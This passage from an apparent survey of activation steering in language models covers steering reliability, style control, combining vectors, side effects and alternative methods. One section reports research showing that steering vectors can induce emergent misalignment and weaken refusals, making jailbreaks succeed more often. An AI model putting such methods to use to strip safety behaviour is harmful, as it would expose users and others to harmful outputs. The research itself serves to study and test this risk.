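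If d_i is the difference between the hidden states of training pair i, and v is the average of these differences, then

directional agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(d_i, v)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when this agreement is high. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studies the question in more detail. It uses layer 13 of the same Llama 2 chat model and 36 of the datasets, with 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 questions to test it. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, with a range from 3 to 50 percent between datasets.

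For example, if two pairs have differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.71. If the differences are instead (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the average is (0.2, 0) and the agreement is 0.20, because most of each difference cancels out. This second average is a poor match for either difference, and steering with it would move an input whose own direction is (−0.2, 1) the wrong way.

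If the differences are all equally long, the agreement is the length of v divided by their length. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as v, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, so the agreement was probably below 0.25. Collecting more pairs would not have helped much, because for most datasets a vector made from 150 pairs already had a similarity above 0.95 to one made from 500.

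Braun also measured how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the vector. Projecting every hidden state onto the direction of v gives one number per example, and the discriminability index is

d′ = |mean(positive) − mean(negative)| / √(½ [var(positive) + var(negative)])

If positive and negative examples have mean scores of 1 and −1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1, and a random positive example scores above a random negative one only about 76 percent of the time, assuming both groups are normally distributed.

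Both measures correlated significantly with a dataset's steerability rank, with the average change in m and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. The correlation with that share is the most convincing, because the length of v has much less influence on whether a question moves in the right direction than on the slope. When training pairs disagree, v is short, so the same α pushes the hidden state less far, and that alone is likely to lower the slope.

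Braun repeated the analysis with directions from two standard classifiers instead of v. Along these directions, the positive and negative examples separated with little or no overlap, even for traits that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model distinguishes those traits clearly, because each classifier was fitted to 1,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

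Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tested seven kinds, some with instructions or worked examples to bring out the trait more strongly. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 with one another, and each steered the model the wrong way on between 29 and 43 percent of the test questions. The same traits were hard to steer with all seven, so Braun attributes this to how the model represents those traits.

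The results for individual questions fit this explanation less well. Two vectors for the same trait often succeeded on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. So a failure on one question can depend on the vector as well as the trait.

### Separation as a warning sign

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for similar predictors in six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, 26 on personality, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. Half of each dataset went into the vector and the other half into the test. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

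SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

Each total is the sum of the variance across all dimensions of the hidden state. The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

They compared SNR with directional agreement and two geometric measures. Manifold capacity is high when the two groups remain separable in only a few randomly chosen dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways the pair differences vary. These are the correlations with steerability:

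| Measure | Range over the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The controls are important because each data point is one dataset at one layer, and some layers may be better for steering almost anything. Controlling for layer shows that datasets with better separation give better steering at the same layer. Controlling for dataset shows that, for the same trait, steering also works better at layers with better separation. SNR passes both tests, but when controlling for dataset, its correlation falls to 0.56 if ranks are used instead of raw values, so it is less reliable for ranking layers exactly.

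SNR contains the squared length of v, so some of this correlation could again arise because longer vectors steer more strongly. Bhattarai and Alhanai partly address this by showing that, on the personality datasets, SNR predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone in every model except the smaller Qwen.

To find out why separation matters, they also built artificial hidden states in which they knew the true direction of the trait:

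x = a·v₀ + Σ b_i v_i

Here v₀ is the true direction, the other v_i are unrelated features, and a is higher on average in positive examples than in negative ones. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the calculated vector matched v₀. SNR's correlation with the number of active unrelated features was only −0.33, and its correlation with how much the features overlapped was close to zero.

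The correlation of 0.91 was almost bound to be strong, because the experiment varied the gap in a, and a larger gap both separates the groups more clearly and brings the calculated vector closer to v₀. The experiment does support a simple explanation, that vectors from poorly separated examples fail because they point in the wrong direction, but it can't show that real models store traits this way.

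SNR and directional agreement take little compute, because the user has already recorded the hidden states to make the vector. A low value of either is a good reason to distrust the vector. Neither study scored steered free text, though, so a high value doesn't guarantee success, especially for style.

Billa's experiments also suggest caution, because information that can be read from a model's hidden states can't always be used to steer it. At the middle layers of a small Gemma model, a trained network could recover many answers to factual questions from the hidden states, but steering there had no effect. Billa distinguishes three cases: the model has not yet computed the concept, it has computed the concept in a form that doesn't line up with the output embeddings, or the two line up and steering with a difference of means works. Vectors for continents raised the probability of the target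 word by as much as 0.77 in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, while vectors for whether a number is odd or even typically changed it by less than 0.01. These tests score only the next word. In Billa's test of refusal, which is closer to a manner of answering, steering at the middle layer worked.

### Which writing styles respond

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, by Melanie Subbiah, Zara Hall and Kathleen McKeown (2026), tests steering on text that people might want. It covers two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 36 stylistic traits from PLUME, a benchmark for writing assistants that adapt to a user's preferences. The vectors come from the persona-vector method.

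Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tuned each vector on short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" They tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, then refined the best strength in steps of 0.1. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the average coherence score had to be at least 75.

| Among the ten best traits in both models | Among the ten worst traits in both models |
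| --- | --- |
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay |
| Formal tone | Tweet style |
| Informal tone | Question-and-answer structure |
| Rhetorical questions | Third-person narrative |
| Capitals for emphasis | Conditional ("if … then") expressions |

For other traits, how well steering worked depended on the model. Steering toward emojis worked very well in Qwen, and toward words that imitate sounds in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often left the trait out.

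Subbiah, Hall and McKeown suggest that the successful traits resemble what chat models often write anyway and affect the whole text. Rhyme is unusual and matters mainly at the ends of lines. This fits how steering works. A fixed vector pushes every token the same way, but a rhyme needs a particular sound at a particular place, and that sound depends on an earlier line. The model's later layers would have to compute both the sound and its place from a constant push.

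The explanation doesn't fit every trait. Capitals for emphasis affect only certain words but steer well, while third-person narrative affects a whole text but steers badly. Familiarity may matter more than how much of the text a trait affects. That would also fit Tan and colleagues' finding that vectors transfer better when the model's normal behaviour is similar in both settings.

### From short questions to summaries and emails

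The next test applied the tuned vectors to longer tasks. The models wrote 125 summaries of news stories, forum posts, encyclopaedia articles, research abstracts and film reviews, and 100 emails based on other documents. Many traits became weaker. Second-person narrative and headed sections transferred badly in both models. But tweet style, one of the worst traits on the short questions, became much stronger in both.

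More traits lost strength in summaries than in emails. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown suggest that this is because summaries are usually impersonal, which makes a strong style less natural. But each task had its own set of traits, and the summary set included difficult ones such as rhyme and screenplay. Testing the same traits on both tasks would show whether the task causes the difference.

GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, whereas GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, so a trait could appear to weaken because GPT-4o scores it more strictly. Tweet style could also have scored higher on summaries because they are already short, like tweets. Scores for unsteered summaries would help to separate these effects from the effect of steering.

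Even so, some loss is likely, because the search for the best strength used only short questions and the vectors came from answers to similar questions. Someone who wants sarcastic emails should probably tune the vector on emails.

### Combining two vectors

A user may want a text that is both formal and full of similes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown compare four ways to apply two vectors, v₁ and v₂, with tuned strengths α₁ and α₂:

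| Method | What it adds to the hidden states |
| --- | --- |
| Orthogonalised | α₁v₁ + α₂v₂′, where v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂·v₁)v₁ / ‖v₁‖² |
| Different layers | α₁v₁ at one layer and α₂v₂ at another |
| Tuned mean | (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) / 2 |
| Unit norm | α (v₁/‖v₁‖ + v₂/‖v₂‖) / 2, with one shared α |

Suppose v₁ is (1, 0), v₂ is (0.6, 0.8) and both tuned strengths are 2. Multiplying each vector by its strength and adding the results gives (3.2, 1.6), which counts their shared part twice. Orthogonalising removes that part from v₂, leaving (0, 0.8), so the total becomes (2, 1.6). The tuned mean is half the original sum, (1.6, 0.8). The unit-norm method first scales each vector to length 1 so that neither dominates because of its length.

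If the two traits have different best layers, the first three methods are identical, because the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods also apply each vector at its own best layer. If both traits have the same best layer, the different-layers method moves the second vector down one layer.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested the pairs on the short questions with the original judge, so a change of task can't explain these results:

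| Model and method | Average trait score | Change from one trait at a time | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, unit norm at layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen, unit norm at layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, orthogonalised | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
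| Llama, different layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama, tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, unit norm at layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama, unit norm at layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression. Only the unit-norm methods kept coherence above 75, and layer 20 gave the better compromise in both models. One trait was often expressed more strongly than the other. In Qwen, unit norm at layer 20 scored 63.0 for the first trait and 49.7 for the second.

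The unit-norm methods may be more coherent mainly because they steer less. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown set the shared α to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer. With two vectors of average length, each one then has an effective strength of

α / (2‖v‖) = 2‖v‖ / (2‖v‖) = 1

Tuning each trait individually allowed strengths up to about 5. If two traits had tuned strengths of 4, the orthogonalised method would start from 4 for each and the tuned mean would start from 2, while the unit-norm method would use 1. A fairer comparison would adjust every method to the same coherence and then compare trait scores. Qwen's results at layer 20 suggest that unit norm might still do well, since it had the highest trait score and much higher coherence than the three tuned methods.

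### Four traits at once

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown then steered the summaries and emails with up to four vectors at once, using trait combinations from the benchmark. One combination for summaries of research abstracts includes a question-and-answer structure, personification, archaic language and the style of a podcast. Trait expression fell with every method as they added vectors, and with four, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. The text stayed coherent with the unit-norm methods but became incoherent with the others. Unit norm at layer 20 gave the best balance of trait expression and coherence for Qwen, and the tuned mean did for Llama.

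Geometry explains part of this. Four vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, add up to a vector twice as long as each one. Adding all four therefore shifts the hidden state as far as doubling the strength of one would, so vectors that are harmless alone can together make the text incoherent.

The unit-norm method avoids this growth by averaging the vectors, but this weakens the steering for each trait. With a fixed α, the effective strength of each vector falls from 1 with two vectors to 0.5 with four. Coherence rose as Subbiah, Hall and McKeown added vectors with this method, and they conclude that α probably needs to increase with the number of traits. It would then have to be tuned again for every combination.

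The four-trait results also include any loss from moving to a new task, so not all of the decline comes from combining the vectors. Some combinations may also be hard to write in any case. One set for emails combines a formal tone, intense emotion, alliteration and second-person narrative. A human writer could manage all four, but a judge might give only partial credit for each.

### Tuning, judges and larger models

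More thorough tuning might improve these results. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tried only two layers and judged each setting from five questions, too few to compare settings reliably. They acknowledge that choosing four strengths together is a hard optimisation problem and that some settings could be better. They also used language models as judges. Earlier researchers had checked the short-answer judge against human judgements for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but that doesn't show how well it recognises rhyme or a radio announcer's style.

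It is unclear whether larger models would do better. In Billa's tests of the Pythia family, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the model with 160 million weights to 9 in the model with 6.9 billion, with no further gain after 2.8 billion. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 16 combinations of dataset and steering method, using a score that combines steering success, coherence and diversity. Here, however, the smaller model did significantly better in 8 combinations and the larger one in 2, and neither was clearly better in the other 6. Two sizes from one family can't establish a trend, and the diversity part of the score may not matter to a user who needs only one good text.

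*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The methods were DoLa, which contrasts the word scores of different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which carry a task from examples into a new prompt. Results varied greatly, and many models showed no improvement or became worse. Because the paper studied different methods, its results are only indirect evidence about style, but they are a good reason not to assume that a method will work on a model it hasn't been tested on.

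Style may also transfer differently between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues' multilingual steering changed answers to a political questionnaire, which gives little evidence about whether a formality vector made from English text would produce formal Turkish.

Steering also needs testing in long conversations. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown mention that models can drift from their instructions over a long exchange, which is one reason for interest in steering, but their experiments cover only single texts. A vector added to every generated token might have the opposite problem. Its effect through attention tends to grow with the amount of steered text, so a strength that suits the first reply could be too high for the twentieth.

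## Unintended changes to the text, and methods that limit them

A steered text can show the intended trait and read smoothly but still differ from the unsteered text in unintended ways. It may give fewer reasons, contradict itself or comply with a harmful request. Most proposed remedies change when, how far or in what direction steering moves the hidden state.

### Changes in how a text makes its case

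*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares steered and unsteered answers to the same questions, using three chat models with 8 to 9 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The paper makes its steering vectors with the paired-answer method of Panickssery and colleagues, from 11 sets of questions about behaviours and opinions, such as seeking wealth, preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, or opposing gay rights. Steering with the opinion vectors is close to stance control, but none of the 11 sets targets a writing style.

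To decide what to measure, Adarsh and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, name the differences in 288 pairs of answers. One person merged its 1,028 descriptions into 26 dimensions. The model then scored each text on each dimension from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). A human scored 120 pairs the same way, and the researchers kept the 15 dimensions on which the human and the model agreed well enough. For 12 of these, agreement on the direction of change averaged 0.48, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neutrality, hedging and persuasion, which would matter a great deal in a study of stance, failed this check.

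Adarsh and colleagues tested three models on 11 datasets along 15 dimensions, and 424 of the 495 tests (86 percent) showed a statistically significant change. The changes are widespread but not necessarily large, because most datasets have hundreds of questions and the models were steered at eight strengths, which gives enough data for even small changes to be significant. Each test also appears to pool all eight strengths, four in each direction, so a change that reverses with the sign of α would largely cancel out.

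Steering made texts more ambiguous in 94 percent of the tests for ambiguity, more contradictory in 91 percent and more metaphorical in 76 percent. Repetition rose in 61 percent, mostly in Qwen and Gemma. Other dimensions did not change in a consistent direction. Formality fell in 46 percent of tests and rose in 30 percent, and the use of evidence fell in 49 percent and rose in 33 percent. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma, so changes seen in one model may not occur in another.

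The human check gives the least support to the most consistent results, those for ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor. Each of these features appeared in fewer than 18 of the 120 pairs. Adarsh and colleagues used a different measure of agreement for them, which averaged 0.90, but two raters can score highly on it by both marking a feature as absent.

Measuring perplexity would not have revealed most of these shifts. Its highest correlation with any dimension was 0.38, in Qwen, for how much the text helps the reader interpret it. Length explains some of the changes, since its correlation with the dimensions that Adarsh and colleagues later tried to correct reached about 0.6. An answer may show less reasoning just because it is shorter.

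### Restoring a lost property with a second vector

If steering makes a text less formal, adding a vector for formality might reverse the change. Adarsh and colleagues averaged the hidden states of unsteered texts that scored 2 for a dimension and subtracted the average for texts that scored 0. With this vector, v_d, the rule becomes

h ← h + αv ± k|α|v_d

where v is the original steering vector and k sets the strength of the correction. The plus sign restores a property that steering removed, and the minus sign removes one that it introduced. They tried the correction at the same layer as v, at a different layer, and at the same layer after removing any overlap with v. All three worked about equally well.

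The correction returned the score to its unsteered level in 78 percent of cases. In 93 percent of those cases, the model also kept its steered preference between the two answers, so both happened in about 72 percent of all cases.

The success rate was 93 percent for evaluative language, 83 percent for formality and 48 percent for repetition. Unsteered texts rarely contain repetition, so Adarsh and colleagues had to make the repetition vector from steered texts, which probably mixed in some of the original steering. Removing extra reasoning worked in 96 percent of cases, but restoring lost reasoning worked in only 63 percent. To restore an explanation, the model has to work it out, which is harder than leaving one out.

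These figures are close to a best case. For each text, Adarsh and colleagues tried seven to nine values of k in increasing order and stopped at the first that worked. With that many attempts, an imperfect judge will sometimes mark a failure as a success. They also report only the best of the three variants for each model, property and direction. Finally, they corrected only texts that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other, and identifying those texts requires an unsteered version of every text.

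The 93 percent figure measures how often the preferred answer stayed the same after the correction, but the model may have preferred that answer before any steering. Adding formality in Qwen still reversed the preference in 39 percent of successful corrections.

A manual check of 484 successful corrections found no defects in 74 percent. Another 16 percent contained repetition and 4 percent were nonsensical. The check covered only corrected texts, so some defects may have come from the original steering.

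### Lower scores on other tasks

Steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the trait. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including some prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma-2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The interventions covered up to 500 concepts, with 72 pairs of training texts for each.

They measured 11 possible side effects, including losses in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, and changes in social bias and in the refusal of harmful and harmless requests. They divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the results. In methods with an adjustable strength, this average loss generally rose with the target concept's score. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one,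 on a scale from 0 to 2, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

An average loss of 0.12 could mean that every ability declined a little or that one or two collapsed. Yang and colleagues therefore also ranked the methods on each measure separately, and the rankings didn't fully agree. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) measures unrelated abilities in six models, but it tests each method at only one calibrated strength, so it can't show how the losses grow as steering gets stronger.

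Weak steering with some vectors raised the smaller model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors, the gain disappeared or became a loss. The concept itself therefore probably interacts with the ability under test, since the direction wouldn't matter if any small disturbance helped.

The losses may be larger than a change of tone would cause. Many of the concepts are topics, and the positive training texts were written under instructions to relate them to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Methods trained on such texts could learn to go off topic, which a vector for cheerfulness need not do.

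Side effects were also larger in languages other than English. In English, a difference-of-means vector lowered the smaller Gemma model's relevance by 0.27 points and its fluency by 0.26, both on scales from 0 to 2. Averaged over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the losses were 0.61 and 0.58, while the concept score rose by 0.31 in both settings. A steering strength chosen on English text may therefore do much more damage in another language without steering any better.

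Steering at high strengths can severely reduce a model's performance. Stickland and colleagues (2024) found that the loss was sometimes roughly equivalent to halving the computing power used to pretrain the model. They reduce this loss by fine-tuning the model so that steered and unsteered outputs stay close on harmless inputs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, though, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to use steering.

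### Steering only when a condition holds

A maths answer doesn't need a sympathetic tone, and the surest way to protect it is not to steer it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues developed a method for this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). It adds a condition vector, c, to the usual steering vector:

h ← h + αv if the hidden state's alignment with c passes a threshold, and h ← h otherwise

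The user also chooses whether the alignment has to be above or below the threshold. For example, a company could make c from customer complaints and other messages, and v from sympathetic and neutral replies. The model would then answer complaints sympathetically and answer questions about opening hours as usual.

Lee and colleagues developed the method for refusal, where an ordinary steering vector makes a model refuse everything. They warn that results depend heavily on the threshold and other settings. A poor refusal vector can also fail to make the model refuse when the method detects the condition correctly.

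The method was not designed for style, where detection may be harder. A request for bomb-making instructions has a recognisable subject, but a message that needs a sympathetic reply could be about anything. The method also doesn't prevent unintended changes to the texts it steers. If the sympathy vector makes replies vague, complaints will still get vague replies.

### When steering weakens safety training

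Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a steering vector can have a similar effect.

They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran both the copy and the original on the same 6,000 programming requests. The steering vector for each layer was the average difference between the two models' hidden states:

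v = average of (h in the fine-tuned copy − h in the original)

They added this vector to the original model with α = 3, throughout the prompt and the first tokens of the answer. They tested the steered model on StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, two collections of harmful requests that together cover 16 categories. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model rated it both harmful and coherent.

The unsteered model gave almost no such answers. Steering raised the rate in all 16 categories, to a higher overall rate than in the fine-tuned copy. On StrongREJECT's six categories, steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in three, the same in one and slightly fewer in two. The steered model's answers were also less likely to contain stray code, which would make them more usable. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the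 rate.

Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the results mainly show that the model stopped refusing, not that it would volunteer harmful advice to someone with an innocent question. The vectors also came from models that Cao and colleagues had deliberately made unsafe, which is very different from making a vector from cheerful and gloomy reviews.

Cao and colleagues also cite work that is closer to ordinary steering. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that vectors meant to make models refuse fewer harmless requests, or write in a format such as JSON, also made jailbreak attacks more successful. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. Anyone who steers a chat model's style should therefore repeat its safety tests with the vector in place.

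Those tests need to cover a range of strengths. Cao and colleagues found that harmful answers became more common as the steering strength α rose, then less common at high strengths as the text degenerated. A vector tested only at high strengths could appear safe just because the model no longer writes coherently enough to give a harmful answer.

### Why excessive strength leads to repetition

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the breakdown at high strengths with a simplified language model. It has no layers after the steering point, each context belongs to a single concept, and training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. A difference-of-means vector then changes the logit of each token z by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for every token. Here

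M(z) = average log P(z | positive contexts) − average log P(z | negative contexts)

so M(z) is high for tokens that are much more common in the positive contexts. After the softmax, the new probability is proportional to

P(z) × exp(αM(z))

M(z) doesn't depend on the current context, so this is a static word bias. Suppose that only three words can follow "The soup was", and that M is 2 for "lovely", 1 for "nice" and 0 for "cold":

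| α | lovely | nice | cold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| 1 | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| 3 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| 4 | 91% | 8% | 0.4% |

"Nice" is a positive word, but as steering gets stronger, its probability peaks at about 40 percent and then falls. A word's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of the words the model would currently choose, and stronger steering keeps raising that average. Eventually, only the words with the highest M become more likely. The model then has fewer and fewer words to choose from, even among those that suit the condition, and the text begins to repeat itself.

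Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 real models, which they tested with 12 concepts, including joy and depression. As the steering vector got stronger, most tokens related to a concept became more probable and then less probable, while a few came to dominate. With a very strong vector for joy, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most probable token instead, so the text showed less of the concept.

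The theory also gives a formula for the damage at low strengths. Near α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, is approximately

½ α² × (variance of M(z) over the next token, averaged over contexts)

The damage therefore grows with the square of α, like the loss from the original hidden state. In the soup example, an α of 0.5 raises "lovely" from 5 to 11 percent and perplexity on ordinary text by about 5 percent. An α of 1 raises "lovely" to 21 percent, but perplexity rises by about 23 percent.

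Steering necessarily makes a perfectly trained model worse at predicting its training data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that it necessarily degrades overall performance, but readers of steered text may want something other than accurate prediction. A model steered to be cheerful should assign lower probability to ordinary text, so part of the increase in prediction error is intended. The result is also compatible with the small gains on MMLU, because answering exam questions is a different task from predicting web text.

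On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off. It levelled off because the rescaling in each layer leaves almost nothing of the original hidden state when α is very large, so the word probabilities no longer depend on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the steering strength at which the text clearly degenerates, then limiting the usual search for the best control at an acceptable quality to lower strengths. This still takes some searching, and the best strength varies with context.

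### Adapting the strength to the text

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the steering strength for each input according to where its hidden state lies in the distribution of hidden states. For example, if the hidden states of training texts lie between −3 and 3 along some direction, an input at 0 can move by 2 and stay in that range, but an input at 2 would end up outside it, at 4. A fixed strength would be either too weak for the first input or too strong for the second.

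Vogels and colleagues report high accuracy on classification tasks and text that stayed coherent. However, they judged text quality by perplexity, which was a poor guide to changes in reasoning or formality in tests by Adarsh and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues' results make it possible to compare fixed and adaptive strengths more directly. PSR, a method by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), learns a steering vector and a gate that sets its strength for each token. These are the changes in English text from the smaller Gemma model, all on scales from 0 to 2:

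| Method | Strength | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | Fixed, one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Learned vector (SSV) | Fixed, one layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| S-PSR | Set per token, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| A-PSR | Set per token, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

At a single layer, the adaptive method did only slightly better on the concept than the fixed learned vector, and its side effects were slightly worse. Using every layer made a much bigger difference. The two learned methods also train their vectors differently, so the table can't isolate the effect of the gate, but it suggests that varying the strength alone is not enough.

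### Affine maps and rotation

Adding a vector moves every hidden state by the same amount, so it can match the average of the target texts but not their spread. An affine map multiplies the hidden state by a matrix as well as adding a vector. Singh and colleagues (2024) derived affine maps that carry one group of hidden states onto another while changing them as little as possible. To match both means and covariances, the map is

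h ← μ₊ + A(h − μ₋), with A chosen so that AΣ₋Aᵀ = Σ₊

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance, with a plus for texts that have the property and a minus for texts that lack it.

For example, one entry of the hidden state might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in neutral texts, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in joyful ones. Ordinary steering adds 3, so the values −1 and 3 become 2 and 6, which are each two standard deviations from the joyful mean. The affine map first halves each value's distance from the neutral mean and then adds 3, so the same values become 3 and 5, which are each one standard deviation from the joyful mean.

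For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries per layer, and estimating the covariances well takes many thousands of texts. A common shortcut is to fit a separate map to each number in the hidden state, as in the example. This needs only 8,192 parameters per layer but does not account for how the numbers in the hidden state vary together.

In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) tested such maps on toxicity. They used influence functions to estimate how much each training text contributes to the concept, then gave more weight to the texts that best express it. They report better steering than with earlier maps, with perplexity and MMLU accuracy largely preserved. The method requires substantial extra preparation, because influence functions need gradients for each text and an approximation of the model's second derivatives.

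Rotation keeps the hidden state from getting longer, which would make strong steering harder for later layers to correct. But a 45-degree rotation still shrinks the part of the state that holds the original information by 29 percent, so rotation can't prevent the loss caused by changing the state's direction.

Angular steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates only the part of the hidden state that lies in a fixed plane. This is gentler, but it limits the effect because rotation doesn't change that part's length. If the length is 10, the component along the steering direction can't exceed 10.

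### Removing unwanted content from the vector

All of these methods depend on a good description of the target. A vector made from restaurant reviews can push the text towards food as well as positive sentiment, and a smaller α weakens both effects. Subspace methods try to separate them by using several directions.

Postmus and Abreu (2024) steer with conceptors, matrices that keep the directions in which the target texts' hidden states are large and shrink the others. At a common setting, a conceptor keeps 90 percent of the component along a direction where the hidden states' average square is 9, but only 9 percent where it is 0.1. Because a conceptor is computed from the target texts alone, one made from restaurant reviews might well keep the food direction.

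Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, add this comparison. Their method, CCS, needs labelled texts for several classes, such as joy, anger and fear. To make a vector for joy, it works as follows:

1. Average the hidden states in each class, then average the class means to get a central point, μ_G.
2. For each class c, compute a matrix S_c that measures how far its hidden states lie from μ_G in every direction.
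3. Subtract the average matrix of the other classes from the one for joy: A = S_joy − r × average of S_other, where r sets the weight of the comparison.
4. Keep the k leading eigenvectors of A, which are the directions in which joy most exceeds the other classes.
5. Project the difference μ_joy − μ_G onto these directions and steer with the result.

Suppose the average squared distance for joy is 5 along pleasantness and 5 along food, and for the other emotions 1 and 8. With r = 1 and no interaction between the two directions, the differences are 4 and −3. CCS keeps pleasantness and drops food, so a raw difference of (2, 1) becomes (2, 0).

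Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90 percent of the training texts from one group of topics. The ordinary vector, measured from μ_G but without the projection, then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46 percent. The CCS vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by 12 percent.

They also compared several methods on six basic emotions. The score is the strongest emotion, from 0 to 100, that a method produced while fluency and relevance both stayed above 85 percent:

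| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 19.7 | 23.2 |
| Angular steering | 22.3 | 27.2 |
| Affine map for each entry (Linear-AcT) | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Difference of means | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| CCS, default settings | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned | 80.1 | 89.4 |

The affine maps did worse than simple addition on emotion, but on personality traits they did better than addition in Qwen and about as well in Gemma. Angular steering barely worked. It may have needed a different range of strengths, but another rotation method, Spherical Steering, also did poorly in Yang and colleagues' tests on the smaller Gemma model, improving the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

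CCS did best, and its default settings gave most of the gain. But its inventors ran the comparison, which left out conceptors, and a language model judged the emotions. In a separate study, 23 people rated 296 texts and ranked the methods in the same order as the judge, though those texts were steered towards topics rather than emotions.

In 20-turn conversations, CCS maintained a joint concept and fluency score of 80 percent, while the other steering methods drifted. This is some of the first evidence that a constant vector can remain effective through a long conversation. The score doesn't measure whether the replies also kept their reasoning and evidence.

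### What the remedies require

| Remedy | Preparation | Work during generation | Properties tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
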